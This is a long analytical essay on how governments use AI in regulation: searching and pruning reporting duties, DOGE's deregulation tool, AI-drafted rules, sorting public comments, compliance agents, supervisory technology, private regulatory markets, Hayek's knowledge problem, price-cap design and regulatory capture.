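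San Francisco used AI for a narrower search, to count the reports required by its codes and resolutions, which contain nearly 16 million words. Stanford University's RegLab, a research group that works with governments, searched the full text with its tool STARA. The City Attorney's Office then asked departments which reports were obsolete, duplicative or unnecessary, according to the office's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology*. The resulting ordinance proposed eliminating or merging 174 reports, about 36% of those the city could amend, the Daily Journal reported.

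Passing the ordinance took much longer than the search. The City Attorney introduced it in June 2025, and the Board of Supervisors passed it by 7 votes to 4 in July 2026. By then it was 362 pages long. Mission Local (2026) reported that several supervisors could not make sense of all the changes, and that the board's clerk, who seldom comments on legislation, called it a "deviation from the norm". The board's president postponed the vote by two weeks. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's Claude to work out what the ordinance would change.

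Melgar agreed with the cuts but voted against the ordinance, because dropping a report is a policy decision and the board was making many of them at once. Another opponent objected that the city would audit its use of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. STARA can find the audit requirement, but it can't determine how much the audit matters for civil liberties. Before the vote, supervisors restored several reports, including one in which the police and the district attorney share data on domestic violence. The board cut about 140 reports, roughly a third of those the code required, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

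RegLab has since done the same for all fifty states. In *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500 million words of state statutes. Nobody had systematically counted the states' reporting duties before, because they are scattered across thousands of separate laws. The number in California had grown by about 400% since 2000, far faster than the state's civil service. One report took 3,500 staff hours and more than $870,000 to produce. Some reports are downloaded five times a year and others tens of thousands of times, with no sensible relation to what they cost.

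These duties fall on government departments, so removing them frees officials' time but doesn't directly save firms anything. Four Maryland agencies recommended dropping nearly 20% of their combined reporting duties, and officials could spend some of the hours saved on inspections or answering firms' questions.

### Choosing which rules to repeal

The US federal government has tried to use AI far more ambitiously. In July 2025 a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk had unofficially led, called for using AI to eliminate half of the nearly 200,000 federal regulations. DOGE's tool, SweetREX, was supposed to pick out rules to repeal and draft the paperwork.

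Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) lists some of the criteria that DOGE gave SweetREX, which was to look for rules that impose costs on private enterprises, limit business innovation or use race-based classifications. The first criterion covers most economic regulation, since a rule that imposes no costs probably has little effect. Kaplow's trade-off weighs the cost of a provision against the harm it prevents, but this criterion counts only the cost. Unless the unlisted criteria made up for that, SweetREX could find costly rules but not determine whether their benefits justified the cost.

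The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried the tool first. In *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, Lambert quotes a HUD employee who said that it sometimes misread the law, reporting that a rule went beyond its statute when the rule was correct. This mistake matters because an agency can easily justify repealing a rule that exceeds its powers, but if the claim is false, the repeal rests on a legal error that opponents can challenge in court.

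DOGE wanted to finish the whole programme by 20 January 2026. Its tool would draft the documents, and government lawyers would edit them. If lawyers spent only ten hours checking each repeal, half of the catalogue, or about 100,000 rules, would take a million hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than 500 lawyers. HUD didn't answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed SweetREX.

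A government could use the same AI software to add regulation or to remove it, depending on the instructions it gives. For example, a search that lists every safety rule on lifts can also show which kinds of lift have none. In Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could do neutral tidying, as people did by hand in Ireland when they removed and modernised old statutes. But they note that the people behind the projects in Ohio, Virginia and Washington openly want less regulation.

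### Drafting in twenty minutes

The US Department of Transportation plans to use AI to write rules as well. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how a version of Google's Gemini could draft a proposed regulation. ProPublica reported on the plan the following month, based on agency records and interviews with six staff members. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and wanted rules to go from idea to White House review in 30 days. Complex rules can otherwise take months or years to write.

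The presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. To demonstrate, the presenter typed in a topic suggested by someone in the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that the document lacked the text of the rule. Most of such a notice is background and explanation, so a draft can be 90% complete by length without including the rule that firms have to obey.

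Filling in that missing part takes expertise. DOT's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, so its rule writers need to know the engineering as well as the existing law. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes an administration working against itself by cutting the workforce while expecting it to do more. Staff who know less about a subject, or have less time for it, will also miss more of the errors in an AI draft.

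So far DOT's plan has produced little that outsiders can judge. One employee said that the department had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, which was unpublished at the time. Zerzan said that the department didn't need "a very good rule" and wanted "good enough". That standard might be adequate for deleting a reference to telegraphs, but it is a strange one for pipeline rules.

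AI may be more useful for testing a rule than for writing it. In *When regulations hinder entrepreneurship, we all lose out* (2025), Nay and Paredes suggest that a regulator could turn a draft rule into code and run many scenarios through it before finalising the text. For a disclosure rule, AI could check which wordings would satisfy the requirement and how different readers might react to them. O'Keefe and Frazier go further and imagine regulators drafting many variants of a rule, with AI systems at the regulated firms responding to each one. An agency could then compare fifty versions instead of the two or three it compares now.

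The first kind of check, on what the text covers, looks practical today. Jersey's clickable maps of draft provisions already do a simple version of it. Predicting how people will react is much harder, because it depends on facts about the market that may not be in any document.

### Sorting public comments

In the US, an agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider the public's responses before it makes or repeals a rule. This procedure is called *notice and comment*. A controversial proposal can attract hundreds of thousands of responses, many of them copies of a form letter, and staff have to find the ones that contain evidence or a legal objection.

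According to DOGE's documents, SweetREX processed more than 100,000 comments in under half an hour. DOGE also told HUD that the tool would cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about reviewing comments were "wildly incorrect". If DOGE overstated how long people take to review them, the saving is smaller than 90%.

Other agencies also use AI to analyse comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool for this. It also reports warnings from former federal officials that courts may overturn rules made with such tools.

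The legal risk arises because an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its decision well enough for a court to see that it wasn't arbitrary, as a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, explains. Suppose 100,000 comments include 100 with new evidence, and the software files 5% of those with the form letters. The agency would then finalise the rule without considering five comments that contain new evidence, and the people who sent them are the most likely to sue. A court could strike down the rule even though the error rate would be excellent in market research.

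The way agencies buy software makes this harder. Private contractors build many of the systems, and government purchasing favours quick commercial deals, often made without a thorough look at how the product works. A second post in Notice & Comment argues that the use of SweetREX by HUD and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau brings these purchasing habits into conflict with the openness that rulemaking requires. If an agency can't find out why its tool grouped certain comments together, it can't explain the grouping to a judge. It could avoid the problem by using AI only to suggest groups and having staff read the substantive comments, but it would lose much of the time saved. Campaigns that use AI to flood agencies with comments would add to the work at this stage.

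### Answers within minutes

Once a rule is in force, firms want to know whether their plans comply with it. Asking the regulator can take months, and asking a lawyer produces an opinion that the regulator may not share. Nay and Paredes propose that regulators run AI agents to answer such questions directly. It would work like this:

1. The regulator encodes a regulation in an AI system, along with its own guidance, court opinions and industry practice.
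2. A firm describes what it plans to do.
3. The agent replies that the plan is approved, that it needs more information, that the plan raises concerns, or that a person at the regulator has to decide. It explains its answer.

For licences and permits, the agent would make a first assessment of whether the application meets the requirements. Nay and Paredes write in a law review article, *How Regulators Can Use AI* (2025), that firms could have feedback "within minutes". Paredes is a former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nay heads the compliance company Norm Ai and so stands to gain if regulators adopt the idea.

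A firm's own AI can only predict how the regulator will interpret a vague provision, however well it reads. Under the proposal, the regulator's agent could tell the firm directly. In Kaplow's model, this lowers the cost of finding out which provision applies, so more firms would ask before acting. California's automated approvals for home solar panels are a small working example, though the requirements for solar panels are much easier to encode than those for a new financial product.

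Firms may hesitate to ask, because asking reveals their plans to the regulator. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest designing the agent so that no human regulator reads what a firm submits unless it becomes relevant to a later dispute. But the firms with the most doubtful plans are the most likely to end up in a dispute, so they would still have a reason not to ask.

If the answer doesn't bind the regulator, a cautious firm will still pay a lawyer to confirm it. If it does, each mistaken approval becomes permission to break the rule, and a competitor or customer harmed by it has nobody to complain to. A regulator could bind itself for a limited time, say a year, and only for the facts the firm disclosed. That would give the firm some security and let the regulator correct mistakes.

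Free answers would also bring more questions. Suppose a regulator gets 500 questions a year and staff spend four hours on each, or 2,000 hours in all. If an AI agent then handles 90% of questions alone, but firms send 10,000 because asking is free, staff would still have 1,000 to answer, which would take 4,000 hours. Firms would be much better served, but the regulator would need twice as many staff for this work.

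### Watching firms

*Supervisory technology* is software that regulators use to monitor firms and detect breaches. A bank supervisor might use it to scan every transaction for signs of money laundering, whereas before its staff could read only a sample. A pipeline regulator might use it to rank thousands of miles of pipe by age, pressure and past leaks to decide where to send inspectors.

Adoption lags behind interest. *Preparing for AI*, a white paper for regulators, cites 2025 research on public bodies in general, which found that 64% were exploring or working on generative AI but only 21% had reached a pilot or deployment. Fewer than a quarter reported high maturity in any aspect of data readiness. The data readiness figure may matter more, because an agency whose records are in scanned letters and incompatible databases can't do much with a better model.

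Evidence of results is even scarcer. *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) describes recommendations on using AI to detect and prosecute violations, issued by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. A report for the conference (ACUS, 2024) calls for agencies to audit their pilots and honestly assess what succeeded and failed. Until agencies publish such audits, the number of them using a tool does not show how many breaches it finds.

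In Kim and colleagues' test on South Korean privacy decisions, nearly six in ten of the system's alarms were false. The share would probably be higher in ordinary use, because most firms are complying on most days. The test used cases the regulator had already taken up, where violations are common.

Even so, such a system can help regulators choose which firms to inspect. If four alarms in ten are real and only one firm in twenty is breaking the rules, an inspector who follows the alarms finds eight times as many breaches per visit as one who picks firms at random. Software can predict which pipeline has a bad weld, but someone still has to dig it up and look. The prediction also depends on readings that the pipeline company supplies, so the software is no use to a regulator without the legal power to demand them. Companies that learn what the software looks for may also adjust what they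 send.

### When detection outruns enforcement

A longer rulebook gives firms more provisions to break. If each of the 1,000 firms in the earlier example has a 1% chance of breaking each provision in a year, 10 provisions lead to about 100 breaches. If the regulator has enough lawyers for 50 cases a year, each breach has at most a 50% chance of leading to a case. With 100 provisions, there are about 1,000 breaches, and that maximum falls to 5%.

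If the regulator had software that checked every firm against every provision and was right 99% of the time, its 100,000 checks would produce about 990 correct alarms and 990 false ones. If each alarm took two hours to review, two full-time employees could sort through them in a year. The regulator would then know about nearly every breach, but at 50 cases a year it would need almost 20 years to deal with them.

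Regulators can resolve many breaches without opening a case. If the regulator sends an automatic warning about each of the 990 breaches it has found and firms correct 80% of them, only 198 are left, or about four years' work. Cheap detection probably helps most with honest mistakes, such as a missed filing. A firm that broke the rule on purpose may ignore the warning, particularly once it learns how few cases follow, as Almendares and Gilbert's model would suggest.

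AI can also help with the cases by assembling evidence and drafting filings. If it halved the work, the regulator could bring 100 cases a year, but it would need to bring 500 to restore the 50% chance that firms faced under the short rulebook. A firm that disputes a penalty can also usually demand a hearing, and the number of hearings depends on judges' time.

Ho and colleagues found that California state agencies may never have filed about 30% of the recurring reports that the law requires. Finding the gaps did not give the agencies staff to write the missing reports, and Ho and colleagues mostly propose cutting some of the reporting duties and designing the rest better. That may be sensible for reports that nobody reads, but it would be a poor answer if the unmet duties were safety checks. The case shows how finding more breaches can lead to fewer rules when a government can't afford to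 enforce them all.

The violators in California were public bodies, so the case is only a rough guide to how private firms would respond. The Boeing 737 MAX case is closer to ordinary regulation, and there too the authorities had plenty of warning. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) points out that before the aircraft's two fatal crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. It also describes that oversight as grossly underfunded. Better detection would have given the agency more warnings when it was already failing to act on the ones it had.

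### Buying oversight from private regulators

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments will ever build enough of this technology themselves. Public agencies struggle to hire top engineers, and they give the ones they have little reason to invent anything. Their proposal, *regulatory markets*, would make oversight a service that firms must buy:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
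2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Every firm in the industry has to hire a licensed regulator, and it can switch to another.
4. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

A private regulator of self-driving cars might require access to the data from every vehicle, use AI to spot risky driving and order changes to the software. Another might achieve the same accident rate by different means and charge less. They would compete on cost and convenience but not on strictness, since all of them must deliver the outcome the government has set. The government would also have less to oversee, since it might watch five or ten regulators instead of the 1,000 firms it watches now.

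Regulators could also work across borders. A company that hired a regulator licensed in three countries could sell in all three under a single system of oversight, while each country could still set its own targets and refuse a licence. This might save a firm facing several national rulebooks more than using an AI to read them all would.

Under this idea, legislators would set targets, and private regulators would write the detailed instructions for each firm, at whatever length they liked, and change them without a new law. The idea is therefore an alternative to longer official rulebooks as well as a way of applying AI. Hadfield and Clark have ties to the industry they had most in mind, as Clark co-founded Anthropic and Hadfield was advising OpenAI.

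The obvious danger is that firms will pick a lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar role before the 2008 financial crisis, when the law shielded them from liability for their errors and no government body formally oversaw them. Hadfield and Clark cite the agencies' failure as a warning, and they accept that the system depends on the government's willingness to revoke licences. That could be awkward with only five regulators, because if they had equal shares, closing one would leave a fifth of the industry looking for another. A small industry may not be able to support even five.

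The government also has to measure the outcome, and it can do that quickly only when the harm is common. It could soon tell a good regulator from a bad one by counting minor collisions. But the fleets a regulator oversees would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before the government could be 95% confident that the rate was below one per 100 million miles. Bank failures are rarer still, and they show that a regulator was too lax only after the harm has happened. Where harms are this rare, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods in advance, which requires the same expertise it hoped to get from them.

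## Does AI give regulators the knowledge that market rules need?

A regulator can know its whole rulebook and still know little about the market it regulates. In the earlier example, the rulebook of 100 provisions reduced harm and misfit by $25 million compared with the rulebook of 10. That assumes the regulator knew what to put in the other 90 provisions. Suppose it knew less, and they reduced harm and misfit by only half as much. Even if AI had cut the cost of reading each provision to a tenth of what it was, or $50, the long rulebook would cost society $42.5 million and the short one $41.5 million.

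AI can supply some of the knowledge regulators lack, mainly facts that someone has recorded or a sensor can measure. It helps less with facts that firms profit from hiding and facts that don't exist until people make a choice. Some rules need much more of this knowledge than others.

### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central authority cannot gather the dispersed, local and changing knowledge that markets use. Economists call this the *knowledge problem*. Hayek was writing about central planning, in which one authority directs the whole economy. Finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if planners had all the facts about resources and people's wants, but those facts are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a little.

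Much of this is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine stands idle half the day, and a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics can't convey such knowledge to a planner, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions.

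That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and prices summarize this. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know about the mine.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) observed in a Project Syndicate column that people have used this argument for decades to reject all kinds of regulation, including price caps and rules on releasing new products. In a recent example, *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites Hayek to argue that legislatures and agencies can't gather the information they need to regulate fast-moving technology well. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm, which courts develop case by case.

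Courts have an advantage over regulators because both sides bring them evidence about something that has already happened. But someone usually has to be harmed before a court can hear the case. A judge deciding whether a drug company took reasonable care also needs much of the same knowledge as a drug regulator.

Hayek's argument is weaker against regulation than against planning. A planner has to decide how much paint to make, in which colours and for whom, while a regulator that bans lead in paint has to know that lead is poisonous and that painters can manage without it. Hayek accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. He also judged arrangements by comparing how fully they use what people know. So a regulator doesn't need to know everything about a market, only enough to improve on what would happen without the rule.

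Knowledge doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Acemoglu points out that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract grain while five million people starved. He also argues that if a few AI companies come to control most information, governments may need regulation to keep economic decisions decentralised.

### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens the case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain's head office and the managers of two of its cafés. They compare the outcomes when headquarters owns the cafés and when the managers own them.

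Ownership matters because no contract can specify everything, such as how hard a manager should work to learn the neighbourhood's tastes. A manager who owns the café can still profit from that effort after falling out with headquarters, and so has more reason to make it. But if headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them. The result depends on two numbers:

- λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on extra effort. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing.
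- α is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get without headquarters, from 0 to 1.

Central ownership is sure to be better if λ, the factor by which coordination multiplies the return, is greater than 1 + 3α, where α is the share of the return a manager could get alone. If that share were 20%, coordination would have to raise the return by more than 60% to meet this condition.

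This condition applies only if headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. Suppose a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, and the manager can't pass that knowledge on. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the café, and local ownership is better however large λ is. This is the model's version of Hayek's argument. AI changes the result by turning *tacit* knowledge, which people use but can't put into words, into data that headquarters can copy. For example, Walmart's head office can now learn from its sales data what a local shopkeeper used to know about customers.

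Headquarters must also be able to process the data. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can handle only *K* of them, central ownership is sure to be better when:

λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

AI raises *K*, the number of cafés headquarters can handle. With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must be above about 2.4 if *K* is 50, but only above about 1.2 if *K* is 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They report that the four largest firms' share of US retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and that firms which invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies already used software to tell its shops when to mix dough. These trends fit the theory, but most began long before today's AI, and other causes may have contributed.

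The prediction is about AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. Even then, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to remain local, for instance where a machine must react faster than a signal can travel or where the law requires a person to decide. People may also keep an advantage in rare situations until AI gets better at handling them.

AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local businesses. Goldfarb notes in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI gave an independent restaurant owner that knowledge, the owner could forecast demand as well as a chain does and might not need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about planned economies.

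The inference from a firm to a regulator is just as doubtful. A café chain can read its own tills and dismiss a manager who falsifies the figures, but a regulator has to get its data from firms that may lose money by providing it. A chain that collects its managers' knowledge in one database learns more about its cafés, but the regulator learns more only if it can see the database.

### Knowledge that exchange creates

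Some economists think AI can't solve the knowledge problem even with perfect data collection. Boettke and Giguère argue in *Markets and Machines* (2026) that prices result from buying and selling, so a planner who replaced the market would have no prices to collect. Entrepreneurs also find out what is possible by trying things and losing money when they are wrong.

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, similarly argues that a planner can't look up a person's preference in advance because it doesn't exist until the person has to choose. The paper uses an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. You probably couldn't say what a can of sparkling water is worth to you if someone asked out of the blue. You find out at an airport, when you can buy one for $1.99 or fill a bottle at the fountain for free. After a five-mile walk on a hot day, your answer may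 be different.

That seems right, but firms forecast such choices all the time. Davidson accepts that AI could use weather data and past sales to predict demand for cold drinks. A forecast can be useful to a shop without being right about each customer. Forecasts are much less reliable for products that nobody has sold before. Davidson also argues that AI can't spot new opportunities because it learns from the past, but this part of the argument is weaker because it rests on the limits of language models in 2023.

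In the 1920s General Motors built an elaborate system for controlling its divisions from the centre, but a downturn in 1924 revealed that it had no reliable figures on how many cars it was selling. Davidson uses this to show that planners inside a firm depend on information from outside markets. But GM largely fixed the problem by collecting more data, from its dealers and from new car registrations.

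Simulations can't yet settle the question. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planning by one centre with planning by several, but its planners use fixed production recipes, so there is nothing for an entrepreneur to discover. It also cites Bowles, Kirman and Sethi, whose reading of Hayek treats the market as a way of processing information rather than as proof that governments should leave it alone. On that reading, how well a market processes information depends on competition, institutions and the kind of knowledge involved.

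The argument about exchange is mainly a reason not to replace markets. Most regulation leaves buying and selling in place, so regulators can still observe prices. The argument applies to regulators when they have to predict how people would behave under a rule that doesn't exist yet.

### What summaries leave out

An agency must simplify what it knows before acting on it. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give an example from the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and kept the extra money. Farmers found it hard to explain how the system was cheating them.

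With AI, a regulator could use thousands of grades instead of a few. Farrell and Shalizi argue that AI would still leave things out, because developers train statistical models to do well on average, at the expense of rare cases. An official who meets a strange case may realise that the policy needs to change, but software may put the case in an existing category, possibly with a high confidence score. This is a particular problem in markets where firms keep inventing products. Better models should make such mistakes less common, but the regulator may not find out which cases the software got wrong.

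Farrell and Shalizi also expect people to game AI reports as they game statistics. When China's central government judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials adjusted the figures. If it relied on AI summaries instead, officials could have their staff write flattering documents for the AI to summarize. The worst precedent is from Maoist China, where provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved.

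AI helps when an agency has the knowledge but can't bring it together. A field office in Nebraska may have files that explain a pattern in data from Florida. Farrell and Shalizi think language models could combine such records remarkably well, and that this would partly ease Hayek's problem. The models would help regulators most where inspectors have written years of reports that nobody has had time to compare.

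### An AI that corrects prices

In *Max*, Parson (2020) imagines an AI of that name running the economy. Max has unlimited computing power but limited data, and Parson calls data the weakest link. If Max gave every firm a production quota, managers could still cut quality or hide problems. If it set all the prices instead, it would have to work out for itself what markets already reveal.

Parson prefers a version that leaves markets in place and corrects prices for *externalities*, the effects of a sale on people who are neither buying nor selling. It would work like this:

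1. The buyer and seller agree on a price, or the seller posts one.
2. Max estimates the harm or benefit to everyone else.
3. It adds a tax for harm or a subsidy for benefit, and shows both sides the new price before they commit.

If a can of solvent sells for $10 and does $3 of damage to a river, the buyer would pay $13. Anyone who values the can at less than $13 would stop buying it. Max wouldn't need to know why anyone wants solvent or how the factory makes it.

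HumanProgress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects that such schemes ignore how property, prices and profit generate information. This objection is strong against the version that sets every price, but much weaker against the one Parson prefers, which starts from market prices and lets firms keep ordinary profits.

Max would still need to put a value on the damage to the river, which has no market price. Governments now estimate such values from surveys and indirect evidence from people's behaviour, methods Parson calls crude. Max could probably do better by combining more scientific data and testing the surveys against what people do.

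Max would also remove monopoly profits, which is much harder. Parson assumes that these profits would be fairly easy to observe, but accepts that the line between normal and excessive returns depends partly on the risk of the business. Regulators of monopolies already face that problem when they set a price cap.

### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | What the regulator must know | What it can leave to others |
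|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which facts buyers lack and could use | Which product suits each buyer |
| Product safety | How the product causes harm and what a safer design would cost | Most of the design, the price and the quantity |
| Pollution charge | How much each firm emits and how much harm a tonne does | How to cut emissions, and which firms should do it |
| Price cap | What the firm's costs are and what they could be | How the firm organises its work |

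Disclosure rules require the least knowledge from a regulator. If lenders have to state the yearly cost of a loan, borrowers can decide for themselves whether to take it. The rule gives the person on the spot more information, which Hayek thought such people needed. The regulator still has to know which facts borrowers misjudge, and the wording tests that Nay and Paredes suggest could help it find out. It also has to check that the lenders' figures are true.

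Product safety depends mostly on scientific knowledge, such as how much force a child's neck can bear in a crash. AI can search injury reports for patterns that no single hospital would notice. It can do less for a product that has just gone on sale, because there are no injuries to learn from yet. The regulator also needs to know what a safer design would cost, which manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate.

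To set a pollution charge, a regulator needs to know a good deal about the harm but little about each firm's costs. Suppose two factories each emit one tonne of a pollutant that does $50 of harm. One could stop for $20 and the other for $80. If the regulator charges $50 a tonne, the first factory stops and the second pays the charge. This costs society $70, made up of $20 of clean-up and $50 of harm. Ordering both to stop would cost $100. With the charge, the regulator gets the better result without knowing either factory's costs.

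The regulator does need to estimate the $50 of harm accurately. If it overestimates the harm and charges $90, the second factory spends $80 to prevent $50 of harm. AI could improve that estimate, and sensors could measure the emissions. Parson expects sensor readings to be more reliable than people's reports, though a firm can still tamper with a sensor or put it in the wrong place.

### Setting a price cap

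A price cap is harder to set because the regulator needs to know the firm's costs, which the firm wants to hide. Suppose a monopoly sells a million units a year, each to a buyer who values it at $15. Each unit costs the firm either $6 or $10 to supply, including a normal return on investment. The firm knows which, but the regulator thinks the two are equally likely.

| Cap | If the cost is $6 | If the cost is $10 | Buyers' average gain per unit |
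|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | No excess profit | No supply | $4.50 |
| $8 | $2 excess profit | No supply | $3.50 |
| $10 | $4 excess profit | No excess profit | $5.00 |

A compromise price of $8, the average of the two possible costs, is the worst choice for buyers, because they would overpay a low-cost firm and lose a high-cost one. The regulator's best option is to allow $10 and accept that the firm may be making $4 a unit in excess profit.

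If the regulator knew the cost, it could set the cap at exactly $6 or $10, and buyers would gain $7 a unit on average. The knowledge is therefore worth $2 a unit to them, or $2 million a year.

Reading more text doesn't reveal the firm's cost. The law may require the cap to cover "reasonable costs" without defining them. A firm with a cost of $6 has a strong incentive to submit the same figures as one with a cost of $10. If it does so convincingly, even an AI that reads every page will still assign the two costs equal probability. AI can catch a firm whose submissions contradict each other, but firms that use AI themselves will make fewer such mistakes.

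*Audits* give the regulator evidence that the firm didn't write for it, such as suppliers' invoices and bank records. Suppose the regulator accepts the cost the firm reports but sometimes audits it. A firm that reports $10 instead of $6 gains $4 million a year. Suppose also that an audit always exposes the lie and removes the gain. If the chance of an audit is 10%, the fine has to be more than $36 million to make lying unprofitable. If AI made audits cheap enough to raise the chance to 50%, a fine of just over $4 million would be enough.

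Even an honest audit may not produce a single figure for the capped product's unit cost. Suppose the firm also sells an uncapped product, and both products share a head office that costs $4 million a year. Charging the whole office to the capped product adds $4 to its unit cost, while charging it all to the uncapped product adds nothing. AI can find every invoice for the office, but the regulator has to decide how to divide the cost between the two products.

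*Live data* from meters and machines is harder to fake, and the supervisory technology that some regulators already use could monitor it all year. But the data shows what the firm spends now, which may be more than it needs to spend. If the regulator lowers the cap as soon as costs fall, the firm has little reason to reduce them. If a one-time investment of $6 million would cut the firm's cost from $10 to $6, for example, it would save $4 million a year. The firm would lose $2 million on the investment if the regulator cut the cap after one year, but gain $2 million if the regulator waited two. So even a regulator with perfect live data may have to promise to wait before using it to lower the cap.

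Comparing firms avoids part of this problem. If twenty similar water companies serve different towns, the regulator can base each company's cap on what the others spend, so a company can't raise its own cap by wasting money. AI could help adjust for differences such as hills and old pipes. The method works less well with few companies, and if AI makes industries as concentrated as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, regulators will have fewer to compare.

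A *menu of contracts* gets information from the firm's own choice. Suppose an audit has established that the cost is now $10. Only the firm knows whether it could reorganise and bring the cost down to $6, at an expense equal to $1 a unit. The regulator offers two contracts:

- The firm charges a fixed price of $8 and keeps whatever it saves.
- The firm charges its audited cost, whatever that turns out to be.

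A firm that can reorganise takes the fixed price of $8 a unit, because it spends $7 a unit in all and earns an extra $1. A firm that can't reorganise would lose $2 a unit at that price, so it chooses the audited cost. The regulator learns from the choice which kind of firm it is dealing with, which it couldn't learn from the audit. It lets the more efficient firm keep the extra $1, but that firm's customers pay $8 instead of $10.

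AI could help the regulator design the menu by estimating from other firms' records how much a reorganisation might save. If the estimate is too optimistic and the regulator sets the fixed price below $7, no firm will take it. The regulator also has to keep its word after the firm has chosen. If a firm expects to lose the $1 next year, once the regulator knows the firm can cut costs, it may prefer to charge its audited cost and not make the savings.

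## Can regulated firms use the same tools to shape or avoid the rules?

In the price cap example, a firm with low costs could earn an extra $4 million a year by convincing the regulator that its costs were high. Gains of that size also give firms a reason to influence what the rules require and to look for ways around them, and AI makes both easier.

AI makes it easier to raise technical objections and search for loopholes, and these look like bigger threats to detailed regulation than AI-written comments. Such comments have drawn the most attention, but the number of comments counts for little in US law. When firms and their opponents fight over a decision, both may also put whatever time and money AI saves them into trying to outdo each other.

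### How firms capture regulators

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to favour the interests of the firms it regulates. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because it can keep out competitors or prop up prices, and often get it.

Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million customers $2 and brings five firms $4 million each. Each firm has good reason to spend $500,000 on lawyers to keep the rule, but it isn't worth an hour of any one customer's time to oppose it. AI could cut that hour to five minutes, but most customers still wouldn't bother, since one more comment would hardly change their chance of saving $2. Faster reading helps more when a consumer group already has the motive and lacks only the staff.

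In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a less obvious kind of capture called *information capture*, the use of large volumes of technical material to make participation in rulemaking too costly for others. A company can do this without bribing or befriending anyone, by sending the agency thousands of pages that officials have to consider and that a small charity doesn't have the staff to read.

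In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters looked at who took part in 90 federal rules on toxic air pollutants. On average, industry filed about four-fifths of the comments. Public-interest groups filed about 4%, and they filed none on roughly half of the rules. Industry also had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with the agency as public-interest groups did before the proposals were published. Some of this imbalance is harmless, because firms know their own factories best. But it leaves officials with few people who can tell them when a firm's figures are wrong.

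### When comments become cheap

Almost all of the 52 US programme offices that GAO surveyed reported making at least some substantive changes to their rules in response to public comments, according to *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026). Broughel, an economist who used to work at the Mercatus Center, thinks AI may ruin this system because it depended on comments being hard to write. A substantive comment took expertise and often a lawyer's time, so an agency could assume that whoever sent one had something at stake and probably something worth saying. Once anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment, agencies can no longer infer this from how polished a comment is.

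Suppose filing a comment is worth $20,000 to a party with real evidence and $500 to anyone else. Only the informed parties file when a comment costs $5,000 to write, but everyone files if the cost falls to $5. With 40 informed parties and 10,000 others, the agency would go from receiving 40 comments, all of them useful, to receiving 10,040, of which 0.4% are useful. At half an hour per comment, staff would need 5,020 hours to read them instead of 20.

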